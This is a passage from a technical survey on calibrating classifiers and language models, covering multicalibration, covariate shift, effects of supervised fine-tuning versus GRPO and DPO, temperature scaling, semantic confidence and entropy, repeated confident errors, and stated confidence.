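(share of all patients in both the group and the bin) × |event rate − average score|.

If older patients with scores near 0.3 make up 5% of all patients, their gap of 0.10 counts as only 0.005. The multicalibration error can therefore be low even when a small group has a large gap.

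One way to build such a score is to find the group and bin with the largest error, shift the scores there by the gap, and repeat. Each shift lowers the Brier score on the calibration data, so the process must eventually stop.

Multicalibration requires outcomes for patients from every group, and often many more outcomes than ordinary calibration. According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026), reaching an error of ε requires on the order of 1/ε³ cases when the list of groups may grow as ε shrinks. Ordinary calibration needs about 1/ε². For an error of 0.05, that means 8,000 cases for multicalibration and 400 for ordinary calibration, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If the number of groups is fixed, 1/ε² is enough for multicalibration too.

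A score that is calibrated for both older and younger patients stays calibrated when their proportions change, as long as the event rate at each score stays the same within each group. Multicalibration does not guarantee calibration if a new treatment changes those rates.

### What requires labels from the new setting

Unlabelled data from the new setting can help with recalibration under covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the class probabilities for any given input do not. If 5% of the photographs in the calibration set are foggy, compared with half of the new ones, one can give each foggy calibration photograph ten times its original weight, reduce the weight of the clear ones so that they make up the other half, and refit the temperature. Reweighting cannot help if the calibration set contains no foggy photographs. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) proposes another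 method for covariate shift and reports lower calibration errors on simulated data.

Unlabelled data cannot show whether the probability of each class for a given input has stayed the same. Suppose two hospitals have X-rays that look alike, and a network gives them the same probabilities of pneumonia, but at one hospital more of the shadows it classifies as pneumonia are old scars. The network is less accurate at that hospital, but no calculation from the X-rays and the network's outputs can reveal this.

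Using a calibrated network's average confidence to estimate its accuracy in a new setting assumes that the network is still calibrated there. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites work by Guillory and colleagues, who found that such estimates became less reliable under natural shifts in the data.

Even a small labelled sample can reveal a large calibration error. If a network reports confidence of 0.9 but gets only 60 of 100 randomly chosen new photographs right, the standard error of its accuracy is about 5 percentage points, so chance cannot plausibly explain the 30-point gap. The same 100 labels are enough to estimate a rough new temperature, but correcting many groups separately would require far more labels.

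## Are a language model's token probabilities calibrated?

A language model is most like an ordinary classifier when it answers a multiple-choice question with a single letter, whose probability is its confidence. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) tested four base models from the AI company Anthropic, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. On the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-bench, a large collection of language tests, the largest model's probabilities were close to the frequency of right answers. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt began with five solved examples. It was also good on a set of logic questions that were difficult for the models.

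The format of the question strongly affects calibration. If the prompt leaves out the options, different wordings of the same answer split the probability. Even when the options are given as letters, some probability can go to tokens that are not valid answers. If a model gives 0.3 to A, 0.1 to B and the rest to words such as "The", its confidence in A should be 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, found that dividing by the total probability of the valid answers raised the AUROC of a small model, Gemma 3 4B, from 0.457 to 0.788 on yes-or-no questions, but made almost no difference for some other models.

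A model that is well calibrated among listed options may still be unable to judge each option on its own. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration got much worse. Even the largest model chose that option too rarely, and showing it 20 solved examples did not help.

### The probability of "True"

The same method can give a confidence for a free-form answer if a second prompt asks a two-option question about that answer. Kadavath and colleagues had a model answer a question, then showed it the question and its answer and asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False. They call the probability of the first option P(True).

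Without solved examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. With 20 examples it was reasonably well calibrated, though the examples improved AUROC less. The models were worse at judging their own answers than answers from smaller models. Showing a model five of its sampled answers before asking about one of them helped, but more for short answers than for computer programs or worked solutions in mathematics.

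Kadavath and colleagues also trained the models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly. After training on trivia, the largest model's predictions were well calibrated on new trivia questions. On a test that asks for the last word of a passage, its predictions were far too low almost everywhere, and their AUROC was 0.61. Adding such questions to the training data raised the AUROC to 0.85.

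### What reinforcement learning does to the probabilities

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known evidence that post-training can harm calibration. It shows two reliability diagrams for part of MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. The base model's points lie close to the diagonal, while the post-trained model's are far from it. Lost knowledge probably doesn't explain the difference, because the two versions were equally accurate on average on the multiple-choice exams OpenAI tested.

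Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain the calibration of base models in the same way as that of trained classifiers: if a simple adjustment of the probabilities could still lower the log loss, training would probably have made it. Take all the texts to which a model gives more than some threshold probability. Suppose they receive 70% of the model's total probability but make up only 60% of the training distribution. If we multiply their probabilities by s and rescale everything to sum to 1, the average log loss changes by

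−0.6 ln s + ln(0.7s + 0.3).

At s = 1 the slope is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, so reducing s lowers the loss. The loss is lowest at s = 0.64, where these texts receive exactly 60%. The argument covers one threshold at a time, so it doesn't guarantee low ECE.

Rewards create no such pressure. Suppose a model cannot tell certain questions apart, and A is the right answer to 70% of them and B to the other 30%. Training gives a reward of 1 for each right answer. If the model answers A with probability c, its average reward is

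0.7c + 0.3(1 − c) = 0.3 + 0.4c.

Suppose answer A is right 70% of the time and a model gives it with probability c. Log loss is lowest at c = 0.7, but the expected share of right answers is highest at c = 1. Always answering A therefore gets the most answers right, but the model's probability for A no longer shows how often A is right.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, moves the probabilities in this direction step by step. It samples several answers to each question and weights each answer by its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If six of eight answers are right, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer gets a weight of 0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. Training then makes the tokens of positively weighted answers more likely and those of negatively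 weighted answers less likely. The signs of the weights stay the same however probable the right answer has become.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other. The loss for each pair depends on how much the probability of the preferred answer has risen relative to the other's since training began. A larger relative rise always lowers that loss, so Xie and colleagues expect DPO to produce overconfidence as well.

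### Supervised fine-tuning compared with reinforcement learning

Most of the recent controlled comparisons use small open models, which outside researchers can retrain. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues trained copies of three sizes of Qwen3, a model family from Alibaba. They trained some copies by supervised fine-tuning, which minimises log loss on the right answer, and others with GRPO. They used 500 examples from either a common-sense test or a content-moderation set, in which the model labels prompts safe or unsafe. For each task they also tested the models on a second dataset not used in training. The table gives the ECE of the 4-billion-parameter model, with accuracy in brackets.

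| Test | As released | Supervised | GRPO | GRPO with a calibration term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 0.210 (77.0%) | 0.088 (79.1%) | 0.170 (81.8%) | 0.129 (79.2%) |
| OpenBookQA (not in training) | 0.107 (88.4%) | 0.048 (89.8%) | 0.067 (92.8%) | 0.019 (93.7%) |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.243 (74.1%) | 0.053 (87.5%) | 0.110 (89.0%) | 0.071 (89.6%) |
| XSTest (not in training) | 0.182 (80.9%) | 0.083 (86.2%) | 0.122 (87.8%) | 0.089 (87.6%) |

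GRPO lowered the ECE, but only because the models made fewer mistakes. A model that is always certain has an ECE equal to its error rate, and on the moderation data the GRPO model's ECE and error rate were both 11.0%. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the ECE far below the error rate, and the improvement carried over to the second dataset in each pair.

The comparison is not quite a fair test of the two training methods, because the GRPO models wrote out their reasoning before answering, while supervised training covered only the answer. Reasoning can produce overconfidence without any further training. Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 reasoned answers per question from the released models. The models gave the final answer a probability above 0.99 in between 95% and almost 100% of these samples, depending on the model and dataset. GRPO can only reinforce outputs that a model already produces,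 so it had almost no moderately confident answers to reinforce.

They then replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different answer. The model switched to the new answer in at least 92% of cases, still with a probability close to 1. After written reasoning, then, the probability of the answer token mostly measures how clearly the reasoning points to that answer. In symbols,

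P(A | question) = Σ P(reasoning | question) × P(A | question, reasoning),

where the sum runs over all the reasoning the model might write. If the last factor is always close to 0 or 1, the model's uncertainty is in the first factor, and one has to sample several answers to see it.

Xie and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model of the same size on seven benchmarks. They measured its confidence as the probability it assigned to the label it chose. For free-form answers, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes".

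| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

They conclude that GRPO and DPO degrade confidence, yet both lowered the ECE, and only DPO reduced AUROC. Supervised training repaired the released model's calibration, while more reward training did not. Because the model had already gone through reinforcement learning before its release, the experiment cannot show how much that first round harmed calibration. Not all released models are badly calibrated. On CommonsenseQA, GLM-4 9B had an ECE of 0.025 without any correction, compared with 0.196 for the Qwen3 model. However, GLM-4 9B's ECE was 0.315 when it judged its own answers to trivia questions.

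Games of chance allow a different check because their true probabilities are known. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, asked GPT-4.1 to flip a fair coin and to roll a fair die. It answered "heads" with an average probability of 0.999 and "4" with 0.92. Every reply was a valid outcome, so high confidence that the reply was valid would have been justified. But these token probabilities were far from the true chances of flipping heads or rolling a 4.

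### Restoring calibration with further training

Xie and colleagues recommend a short round of supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning. The choice of training text affects accuracy, which fell from 92.5% to 83.1% when they trained on the original solutions from a set of school mathematics problems, but rose to 94.6% when they used the model's own correct solutions instead. Their ECE of 0.034 applies to the benchmarks used in training and is weak evidence of calibration on unfamiliar tasks.

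Better calibration made the model's confidence more useful in a test with trivia questions, where the model looked up documents whenever its confidence was below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a lookup only from 25% to 31% for the released model, because nearly all its confidences were close to 0 or 1. For the fine-tuned model, the share rose from 2% to 84%. At a threshold of 0.7, the fine-tuned model looked up documents for 58% of the questions and achieved 95% of the accuracy gain it would have had from looking up documents for every question.

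According to Yaldiz and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues (2025) restored calibration after preference training with a modified supervised loss, for models that answer without reasoning. Yaldiz and colleagues instead change reinforcement learning itself. Their method, in the last column of the earlier table, trains the reasoning with GRPO but applies log loss to the answer token. The target is a probability of 1 for the model's answer if it is right, and an equal probability for every option if it is wrong.

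These targets still favour some overconfidence. If an answer to a two-option question is right 70% of the time, its average target is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. Yaldiz and colleagues accept this to keep the final answer consistent with the reasoning, because a target below an equal share of the probability could make the model choose another option. They report that adding post-hoc calibration usually gave the best result.

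### A temperature for each model, task or token

Correcting a model's probabilities after training takes much less computation than training it further. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found on three tests that a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected the overconfidence of a model trained with human feedback. Reinforcement learning had apparently sharpened that model's probabilities much as a low temperature would. The researchers warned that more intensive training might distort probabilities in ways that no temperature could correct.

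A temperature fitted on one task may also be wrong for the next, and users constantly give language models new tasks. Shen, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Thermometer*, trained a small auxiliary network to predict the right temperature from unlabelled questions. For each question, the network ψ takes the language model's internal representation φ(x) and outputs a temperature. The method then averages these over the N questions available from the new task:

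T = (1/N) Σ ψ(φ(xₙ)).

Shen and colleagues trained their calibration method to minimise log loss over many labelled tasks, with a mild preference for temperatures near 1. They tested it with Meta's LLaMA-2-Chat 7B on each MMLU subject after training it on the other 56. For free-form answers, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". They tested the method for these answers on six datasets not used in training.

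| Temperature | ECE, MMLU | ECE, free answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.260 | 0.127 |
| One, fitted on other tasks | 0.119 | 0.071 |
| Predicted for the new task | 0.078 | 0.065 |
| Fitted on the new task's own labels | 0.062 | 0.029 |

On MMLU, a single temperature fitted to other tasks removed more than half of the calibration error. The predicted temperature removed much of the rest and lowered the ECE in all 57 subjects. Its advantage over the single temperature was within the margin of error on free-form answers, and also for LLaMA on 23 more varied tasks from BIG-bench. A temperature fitted to the task's own labels did best, but Shen and colleagues found that it takes about thirty labels to beat the predicted temperature on MMLU.

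The auxiliary network also transferred between MMLU and BIG-bench. When trained on the 7-billion-parameter model, it improved the calibration of the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions. All these results come from one generation of chat models that answer without long reasoning.

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, instead predict a separate temperature for every token. They report improvements of 10% to 50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks. But finer adjustment is not always better. Shen and colleagues got slightly worse results with a separate temperature for each question than with one average temperature for the task.

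*Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) found that GPT-4o Mini returned a confidence of 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o on 22.7%. Temperature scaling cannot separate these answers because their confidences are identical. A post-hoc correction still reduced GPT-4o's ECE to 0.048 on MMLU and to 0.048 or less on the other benchmarks.

### Why a token temperature does not rescale whole answers

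These corrections act on one token at a time, which is enough when the answer is a single letter or "Yes". For a longer answer, suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. Two equally likely tokens can follow A, and only one can follow B. The model can then write three strings: A1 and A2, with probability 0.3 each, and B1, with probability 0.4. Applying a temperature to each token in turn generally gives these strings different probabilities than applying it to the three strings as if they were classes.

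| Method | A1 | A2 | B1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| T = 0.5, each token | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| T = 0.5, whole strings | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| T = 2, each token | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| T = 2, whole strings | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.37 |

At T = 0.5, applying the temperature to whole strings makes the most likely string, B1, even more likely. Applying it to each token makes B1 the least likely of the three, because A's probability as the first token rises to 0.69 and is still split equally between its two continuations. At T = 2, which should reduce confidence, applying the temperature to each token raises B1's probability from 0.40 to 0.45.

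The two methods differ because token scaling rescales the probabilities after each token. Both methods raise every probability to the power 1/T. Whole-string scaling then divides all the results by the same total, while in token scaling the divisor at the second step depends on the first token. At T = 0.5, this divisor is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 after A and 1² = 1 after B, which doubles the probabilities of A1 and A2 relative to B1. Token scaling therefore guarantees that the most likely token stays the same at each step, but not that the most likely whole answer does.

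As Mattei and Loureiro point out, people usually adjust a language model's temperature by hand to make the text more or less varied. Most of them are not trying to calibrate the model.

### Access to the probabilities

Many commercial interfaces do not return token probabilities, so outside users cannot apply any of these methods to them. Others return only some of the probabilities. When Toney-Wails and Wails ran their tests in 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek gave the probabilities of only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. These are usually enough for a question with four lettered options, since temperature scaling works without the logits. They are too few to compute the probability of every answer a model might have written, because the interfaces gave alternatives only at each step of the answer it wrote.

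## How can confidence be measured when an answer can be worded in many ways?

Suppose a language model is asked for the capital of France and writes "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It is Paris" with probability 0.3 and "Lyon" with probability 0.2. The most likely string has probability 0.5, but the most likely meaning has probability 0.8, because the first two strings give the same answer. The most likely string can also give the less likely answer. If the three probabilities were 0.35, 0.25 and 0.40, "Lyon" would be the most likely string, although the model would name Paris 60% of the time.

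Nobody can list every string a model might write, so researchers estimate the probability of each meaning by sampling. They ask the model the same question many times and sort its answers into semantic classes (groups of answers with the same meaning). The semantic confidence is the share of answers in the largest class, so if 40 out of 50 answers name Paris in some form, it is 0.8. This method requires only the text of the answers, so it also works for commercial models that don't return token probabilities.

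### Sorting answers by meaning

A common way to sort the answers is to have a second network judge whether each of two answers implies the other. "Paris" and "It is Paris" imply each other, so they go into the same class. "Paris" implies "a city in France" but not the reverse, so these go into separate classes. A language model can also reduce every answer to a short standard form. For mathematics, a program can compare the final numbers. Sorting errors change the result. If the two wordings of Paris were put into separate classes, the semantic confidence in the opening example would drop from 0.8 to 0.5.

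Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread over all the classes:

H = −Σ P(class) × ln P(class)

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues used it in 2024 to detect hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers. Semantic entropy is zero when every answer means the same thing. In the opening example it is 0.50, while the entropy over the three strings is 1.03. Two questions can have the same semantic confidence but different semantic entropies. If 60% of the answers share one meaning and the other 40% share a second, the entropy is 0.67. If the other 40% are split equally among four meanings, it is 1.23.

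Entropy can rank answers, but it must be converted to a probability before it can be calibrated. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* that earlier work on semantic uncertainty had mostly tested discrimination and ignored calibration.

Semantic confidence also depends on the sampling temperature. At temperatures near zero, a model gives almost the same answer every time, so its semantic confidence is close to 1 whether or not the answer is right. Lamb and colleagues found that the fixed temperatures researchers usually choose gave poorly calibrated semantic confidence in three post-trained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Fitting one temperature on held-out answers improved calibration and discrimination, and worked better than predicting a separate temperature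 for each token. They argue that the per-token method, which is more flexible, overfits to filler words. This improvement is not guaranteed for other models, because a token temperature does not rescale whole answers.

### Why training on tokens can calibrate meanings

A base model learns to predict tokens, and nothing in its training mentions meanings. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, by Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple, explains why its semantic confidence can be calibrated anyway. They define calibration relative to a grouping function B, which assigns every possible answer z to a question x to a class. The probability of class k is then

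P(k | x) = Σ p(z | x), summed over all answers z with B(x, z) = k.

A model is calibrated with respect to B if the probability it assigns to its top class matches how often that class contains the right answer. B usually groups answers by meaning, but it could also group them by language or length, and a model may be calibrated for one grouping and not for another.

Suppose a model has a semantic confidence of 0.8 on many questions, but its most frequent answer is right for only 60% of them. Reducing the probability of every string in the top class until the class has a probability of 0.6 would lower the model's log loss. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated with respect to B exactly when no such adjustment based only on semantic confidence can lower its log loss. They then assume, as Błasiok and colleagues did for classifiers, that training has already made any improvement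 that is easy to learn.

The adjustment may be hard to learn because the model writes one token at a time. In the opening example, the first word is "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It" with 0.3 and "Lyon" with 0.2. To lower the confidence in Paris to 0.6, the model has to change these probabilities to 0.375, 0.225 and 0.4. It must therefore reduce the probability of "It", which makes sense only if the network can predict that an answer beginning with "It" will end up naming Paris. In general, if the adjustment multiplies the probability of every string in the top class by s before rescaling, the new probability of each token is proportional to

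old probability × (1 − g + s × g),

where g is the chance that an answer continuing from that token will fall in the top class. Here s is 0.375, and g is 1 for "Paris" and "It" and 0 for "Lyon". Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small addition to the network can compute the new probabilities once it has the values of g.

A base model should therefore be calibrated over meanings if it can predict, from the question alone, how its answers will be distributed, even if it does not know which answer is right. Only the link between calibration and log loss has a complete proof. For the rest of the argument, Nakkiran and colleagues prove weaker versions and rely on experiments.

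The theory predicts good calibration for base models that answer directly. It makes no prediction for models trained with rewards, because they do not minimise log loss. It also gives no reason to expect calibration when a model reasons step by step, since a model usually cannot predict the answer to a hard calculation before doing it.

### Base models, post-trained models and reasoning

Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 650 evaluations. The models came from Alibaba, Google, Meta and Mistral and had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions in a few words, in a full sentence or after written reasoning. For every question, they showed the model five solved examples, sampled 50 answers at a temperature of 1 and sorted the answers into semantic classes. They measured calibration with SmoothECE.

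Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, whether they wrote a few words or a sentence. These included models with fewer than a billion parameters, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. Kadavath and colleagues had found that larger models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but that pattern does not seem to extend to semantic confidence.

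Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually overconfident. One comparison used three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with the same fine-tuning followed by DPO. The DPO version was clearly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, because supervised fine-tuning minimises log loss and DPO does not, but the comparison covers only one family of models.

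Base models that reasoned before answering were underconfident on mathematics. Suppose a model solves each problem correctly in 70% of its attempts and makes different mistakes in the rest. Across 50 attempts, its most frequent answer is almost certain to be the right one, so its accuracy is nearly 100%, but its semantic confidence is only 0.7. The same base models were calibrated on the same kinds of problem when they answered immediately, so the difficulty of mathematics does not explain the underconfidence. Post-trained models that reasoned were underconfident on school problems and overconfident on competition problems.

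Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed mechanism directly. They took Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes and trained a LoRA, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model, to predict the distribution of the model's answers from the question alone. For a model that reasons, the LoRA had to predict the final answers without writing out the reasoning. The closer its predictions were to the actual distribution, the better calibrated the model tended to be. The test covered three answer styles on one set of school mathematics problems, so it supports the mechanism but provides little evidence about other subjects.

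The theory also requires questions that resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect worse calibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where a model may repeat a popular mistake with high confidence.

### Commercial models and small samples

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to five commercial models in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*. They call the ECE of semantic confidence Sem-ECE and examined how the limited number of samples distorts it.

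Using the same samples to choose the most frequent answer and to measure its frequency makes the confidence too high on average, a bias statisticians call the winner's curse. Suppose a model gives two answers with equal probability. In ten samples, one answer will usually lead by chance, and the leader's average share is 0.62. With 50 samples it is 0.56, still above the true 0.50.

One can instead choose the answer using half of the samples and measure its frequency in the other half. This gives an unbiased estimate of the chosen answer's probability, but the chosen answer is sometimes not the model's most likely one. If two answers have true probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, choosing from 25 samples picks the less likely answer about 15% of the time, so the average estimate is 0.57 instead of 0.60.

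Wang and colleagues sampled 50 answers per question on three benchmarks: SimpleQA (short factual questions), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) and PopQA (questions about mostly obscure people and things). GPT-5.4 sorted the answers into classes. The table gives each model's accuracy, followed by its ECE when separate samples are used to choose an answer and to measure confidence in it.

| Model | SimpleQA | Humanity's Last Exam | PopQA |
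|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34%, 0.179 | 10%, 0.452 | 40%, 0.261 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48%, 0.345 | 21%, 0.440 | 51%, 0.389 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 61%, 0.172 | 15%, 0.523 | 51%, 0.307 |
| Grok 4.20, non-reasoning | 23%, 0.349 | 7%, 0.584 | 41%, 0.302 |
| Mistral Large | 26%, 0.512 | 5%, 0.675 | 39%, 0.474 |

Using the same samples for both steps raised the ECE by only 0.006 to 0.020, which is far too little to explain these errors. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had an average semantic confidence of about 0.84 on SimpleQA but was right only 48% of the time. The results are consistent with the overconfidence that Nakkiran and colleagues found in many post-trained models, though all three benchmarks are difficult, which makes overconfidence more visible.

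Using separate samples can lower ECE without making the confidence estimate more accurate. Separate samples push confidence down, which reduces the measured error of an overconfident model even when the estimate has moved away from the true value. Wang and colleagues show that, with 50 samples, the method is sure to be closer to the true value only when the top two answers are within about 0.09 of each other. Sampling 50 answers also takes about fifty times as much computation as answering once, which is acceptable for an evaluation but rarely for everyday use.

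### Is this response right, or can the model solve the question?

Suppose the correct answer is "Paris", but a model answers "Lyon" in 80% of its attempts and "Paris" in 20%. Its semantic confidence in "Lyon" is 0.8, while the chance that its next response will be right is 0.2. A perfect judge who sees that response would give it a confidence of 1 if it is "Paris" and 0 if it is "Lyon".

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, distinguish response calibration, which compares confidence with the correctness of one response, from capability calibration, which compares it with the share of all the model's possible responses that are right. They prove that, for a confidence given before the response,

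capability Brier score = expected response Brier score − variance of correctness.

In the example, a confidence of 0.2 has an expected response score of 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. Subtracting the variance, 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, gives a capability score of zero because the confidence equals the model's probability of answering correctly. The expected response score comes entirely from chance in sampling.

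The chance of solving a question is more useful for deciding how many attempts to pay for. If each attempt has a 0.2 chance of success, the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59. A single response is not enough to estimate this, because the estimate would be 1 if the response was correct and 0 if it was wrong, for any number of attempts.

Yang and colleagues trained a probe, a linear function of a model's internal activations, to predict from the question alone how often the model would answer correctly. They tested it on 500 competition mathematics problems, using its predictions for Qwen3-8B to estimate the chance of at least one correct answer in 64 attempts, with a mean squared error of 0.013. Estimating the same chance from whether one response was correct gave an error of 0.154, even though that method used the answer key. Running the probe takes less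 computation than generating a single token, but training it requires many marked responses to similar questions.

Semantic confidence cannot replace such an estimate, because it does not indicate whether the most frequent answer is correct. For models that reason, both kinds of confidence can be useful at different times. *CALIBER* (2026) trains a model to give one confidence before reasoning and another afterwards. The target for the first is the share of the model's sampled attempts that succeed, and the target for the second is whether that particular attempt is correct.

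### Consistent answers can be wrong

A model that has learned a false fact may repeat it in all 50 samples, which gives a semantic confidence of 1 and a semantic entropy of zero. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* that most uncertainty methods for language models share this weakness. Clustering can measure how tightly a set of answers groups together, but not whether the largest group is right. Chen and colleagues also found that different methods disagree about which questions are uncertain. They compared the 10% of questions ranked most uncertain by semantic entropy with the 10% ranked most uncertain by P(True). Of the questions on at least one list, only 8% were on both.

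These methods fail when a model keeps repeating the same error. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) cites an experiment by Tan and colleagues, who sampled 15 answers per question and separated the errors a model repeated every time from its other errors. Semantic entropy distinguished the other errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.88, but for the repeated errors its AUROC was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing.

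Such errors are more common with some models and questions than with others. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples from three GPT-4.1 models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of the full GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) notes that earlier work had not measured the share of all errors that occur when a model is highly consistent. Ding's figures imply that this share was about 70% for GPT-4.1 and about 40% for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini with written reasoning.

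The questions in GPQA have four lettered options, so some of this agreement may reflect a preference for certain positions. When Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%. A few of the official answers may also be wrong. But models repeat errors in free-form answers too. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) compared nine errors by a DeepSeek model and eight by Claude Sonnet with three additional samples each. Although the wording changed between samples, all three supported the original error in four of the DeepSeek cases and two of the Claude Sonnet cases.

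Reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more likely to match each other. Althoubi ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, keeping the weights the same, and calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. If three of five wrong answers are identical and the other two are unique, the chance is (3 × 2)/(5 × 4) = 0.3. Reasoning raised this figure in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.38 to 0.51 for the 8-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics.

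Reasoning also made the models more accurate. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. The two effects roughly cancelled when Althoubi chose the final answer by majority vote. On the competition problems, voting over eight samples removed about a quarter of the errors with or without reasoning.

### What can make consistency a better guide to truth?

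One defence of semantic confidence is that it should measure what a model believes, even if the belief is false. Chen and colleagues reply that a measure that assigns high confidence to a hallucination is of little use for safety. That is a fair reply, but their conclusion that consistency cannot indicate correctness is too strong. The base models that answered directly were calibrated, meaning that their consistency matched their accuracy, because training on log loss had made how often they gave an answer match how often it was right. The objection applies much better to post-trained models, whose training does not preserve that match.

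Post-hoc calibration on answers marked right or wrong can partly correct confidence that is based on agreement between samples. If a model's answers are right only half of the time when its samples nearly all agree, calibration can lower the confidence for such cases to about 0.5. This fixes the calibration error but does not identify which answers are wrong. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) instead trains the model with a reinforcement learning reward that combines the correctness of each sampled answer with its consistency with the others. This changes the distribution of answers from which the confidence is calculated.

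Chen and colleagues want researchers to test uncertainty measures specifically on confident errors, because easy cases dominate an average such as AUROC. They propose choosing a threshold that flags fewer than 0.1% of correct answers, then reporting the share of wrong answers it flags. This test needs thousands of correct answers, because with only 1,000, the threshold could not flag even one of them.

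Another remedy is to compare the model with other models, which may not have learned the same false fact. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, estimate epistemic uncertainty as

average similarity among the model's own answers − average similarity between its answers and other models' answers.

Suppose similarity is 1 when two answers mean the same and 0 otherwise. One model always outputs "Lyon", but only one of four other models does. The first model's answers have an average similarity of 1 with each other and 0.25 with the other models' answers. Its epistemic uncertainty is the difference, 0.75, even though it is perfectly consistent. Hamidieh and colleagues add this to the inconsistency among the model's own answers to get its total uncertainty.

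They tested the method on ten tasks with five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They compared two samples from each of the five models with ten samples from one, so that both approaches used ten samples. Among the 5% of answers on which a model was most consistent, wrong answers had clearly higher epistemic uncertainty than right ones. Total uncertainty had a higher average AUROC than inconsistency alone on every task, with the largest gain, 0.15, on questions that require combining several facts. On SimpleQA, it raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o, but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These figures measure discrimination. Total uncertainty is not a probability, so it would need post-hoc calibration before anyone could use it as a confidence.

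Comparing models' answers works best when models tend to agree only on correct answers. It was less useful for summaries, because two models can write different summaries that are both good. It also fails when the models make the same mistake. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions, and they chose the same wrong option on ten of those, about twice as often as expected by chance. All four models were wrong on six questions, although the answer key may have been wrong for some of these.

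## Can a language model say how sure it is?

Asking a model to state its confidence as a number takes less computation than sampling many answers. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ends each multiple-choice question with a request for the probability that the answer is right, as a whole number from 0 to 100. The prompt defines 100 as complete certainty, 50 as a coin flip and 25 as a random guess among four options. Dividing the number by 100 gives the stated confidence. Like sampling, this method works however the answer is worded and doesn't require access to token probabilities.

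A language model generates its stated confidence one token at a time, like any other text, so the number may not match other measures of the model's confidence. Suppose a model reasons about the capital of Australia, answers "Canberra" and states a confidence of 90%. The token probability of "Canberra" may be 0.99 because the reasoning has already named the city, while the model may give that answer in only seven of ten attempts. Training on text teaches a model which numbers people tend to write after an answer, but does not require those numbers to agree with the model's own probabilities.

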